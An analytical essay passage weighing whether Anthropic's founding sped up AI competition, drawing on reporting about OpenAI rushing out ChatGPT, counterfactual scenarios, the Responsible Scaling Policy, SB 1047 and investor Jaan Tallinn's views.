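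Another person Anthropic invited to invest in that round declined. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, and he suspected the company was inviting people from the safety community partly for their endorsement.

Other sympathisers were uneasy about Claude. An anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum posted a plea called *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, then deleted most of it. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's staff were already thinking about such arguments. Another thought somebody should write a more detailed version of the post. This commenter also thought many newcomers to AI safety approved of Anthropic by default because of its links with effective altruism.

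People in AI safety feared "acceleration risk," which Hao defines in *Gods and Demons* as the danger of setting off competition that speeds up AI and brings AGI closer. She describes this vocabulary spreading through the industry in 2021 and 2022, but the founders knew the idea earlier. Amodei had warned colleagues about an arms race in 2017, and he championed the promise in OpenAI's charter that was meant to prevent one.

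The founders probably foresaw that a new laboratory might intensify competition. But someone can foresee a harm and still expect a larger benefit, as Tallinn apparently did when he invested. The founders also seem to have thought that they could avoid provoking rivals as long as they kept their best model private, and they may have been wrong about that.

### A rumour in November 2022

Reuters has the strongest evidence that Anthropic sped up a rival. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November, so Altman must have given the order around the middle of the month.

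If this is right, holding back Claude did not prevent the race that Amodei feared, because a rumour about it was enough to make OpenAI act. Keeping a model private gives its owner extra time only if competitors do not know about it or do not feel threatened by it, and Anthropic could guarantee neither.

The rumour probably brought ChatGPT forward by months rather than years. Two weeks is too short to train a large language model, so OpenAI must already have had the model and probably most of the software. It also had GPT-4, which it released in mid-March 2023. Without the rumour, OpenAI would probably have released some kind of public chatbot by then, in which case Anthropic brought the release forward by about three and a half months at most.

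Even a few months could have mattered, because other companies were waiting for proof that chatbots would sell. Hao reports that Google's leaders treated ChatGPT as an emergency, and that Meta and the Chinese technology companies committed far more money only after its success. If Anthropic's chatbot brought ChatGPT forward, it may have brought forward these reactions and the spending too. But OpenAI had other competitors. Google had shown its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 without releasing it, and news about LaMDA might have had the same effect on Altman a little later.

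The rivalry has continued. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the break between OpenAI and Anthropic for a "race-like dynamic" towards more powerful models. Reuters describes a similar contest over going public. Many advisers expected OpenAI to move first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at each company had pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans.

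The two companies would probably have competed for customers and investors in this way whatever the founders' reasons for leaving. OpenAI's reaction in 2022 is evidence that Altman felt urgency, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how urgent AGI seemed to the seven people who had resigned two years earlier.

### Worlds without Anthropic

Whether the founding made the race worse depends on what the founders would have done instead. The table gives rough guesses for four cases.

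| What the seven do after 2020 | OpenAI | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | Keeps its scaling experts and perhaps finishes GPT-4 sooner | One fewer frontier company |
| Join DeepMind | Loses them | A stronger rival with far more money than a start-up |
| Do theoretical or policy work | Loses them | One fewer frontier company |
| Found Anthropic | Loses them, then hurries to beat their chatbot | One more frontier company |

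The critics' case is strongest if the founders would realistically have gone into theory or policy instead, as Christiano did. OpenAI would then have lost much of the team that built GPT-3, and Altman would have had no Anthropic chatbot to beat. But most of the founders were experts in large models, and at least some would probably have kept building them somewhere.

The same people can speed up AI more by working at two competing companies than by working at one. Defenders of Anthropic's founding often leave this out. They assume that the founders would otherwise have used their skills at OpenAI, in which case the founding only moved talent and may even have slowed GPT-4. But by December 2020, Amodei would not stay at OpenAI on the terms Altman offered.

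OpenAI soon had new safety staff after the founders left. According to *Gods and Demons*, the growing AI safety community "swelled Anthropic's ranks" while also replenishing OpenAI's safety team. Defenders could say that Anthropic therefore did little lasting harm to OpenAI's safety work, while critics could say that there were enough safety researchers to influence OpenAI without a second company.

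A broader defence is that other laboratories were already scaling up. The evidence in *Empire of AI* is mixed. After GPT-3, DeepMind gave more resources to large language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling them, which shows that an idea can spread between companies when one person changes jobs. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to combine its compute and train one giant model, but its leaders did not take up the idea until after ChatGPT. Meta's leaders were not interested either. Hao concludes that OpenAI was unusually willing to spend so much before anyone had shown that the technology would pay.

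If Hao is right, "someone else would soon have done it" is a poor excuse for building GPT-3. It works better as an excuse for founding Anthropic, because by December 2020 GPT-3 and the scaling laws were public, and the founders could not have undone that by taking other jobs. OpenAI also had Microsoft's money and was about to start on GPT-4. So Anthropic's founders may have sped up AI more through their work at OpenAI than by leaving it.

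Tallinn defends his investment with a similar counterfactual. He argues that well-known AI founders can raise money easily, so Anthropic would have started with venture capital if he had refused. This is plausible, given the founders' record. If he is right, the company did not depend on his money, but that does not answer the criticism of the founders, who would still have started it with other investors.

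He also thinks the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, they were willing to turn down easy money to keep control, which suggests they were not simply trying to start as fast as possible. They still raised their first funding quickly, so this choice may have delayed them very little.

### Did a careful rival raise standards?

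Defenders also argue that the frontier is safer with Anthropic than without it, even if AI advances faster. Without companies that take the dangers seriously, they say, people who do not would make all the decisions about the most capable models. Amodei told Perrigo that Anthropic was trying to pull the industry "in a direction where everyone can be the good guy".

The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed the company not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies soon afterwards. But the British government had asked the leading companies to describe such policies before its AI Safety Summit, so the two companies may have been responding to the government as much as to Anthropic. Anthropic had also been promoting the idea to officials,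 and a company without a frontier model might have found it harder to get their attention.

Adopting a policy is also easier than keeping it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without publicly defining the fourth. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Christiano, who in 2023 became one of the trustees with a say over Anthropic's board, thought policies like this could greatly reduce the risk but not replace regulation.

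On regulation, critics point to SB 1047, a California safety bill. Anthropic opposed the original version, partly because it let the state sue companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic cautiously supported it, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic's original position was weaker than many safety advocates wanted, though its later support was unusual for a company that the bill would have regulated.

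By April 2023 Tallinn had lost confidence in steering AI companies through investment, and he told Semafor that his original plan had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Clark said that Anthropic's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more concerned with safety than any other lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such AI models.

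His two judgements are compatible because Anthropic could be more careful than OpenAI and still have made OpenAI less careful. They also explain why critics and defenders often argue about different questions. Defenders compare Anthropic with OpenAI, while critics compare a world with both companies to a world with only OpenAI.

### Would a later start have done less harm?

If haste was the problem, starting later should have done less harm, and there is some reason to think it would have. In 2022 very few companies could have built a chatbot that worried OpenAI, and Anthropic was one of them because it had started in early 2021. A company founded in 2023 would have joined the many competitors that ChatGPT had already attracted, and would have made less difference to how fast they moved.

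But the founders would also have had less influence over safety if they had waited. A company founded in 2023 could hardly have had a frontier model and a safety policy ready when governments began asking for such policies that autumn. Starting early gave Anthropic more power to set an example, but the founders could not gain that power without the risk of frightening rivals.
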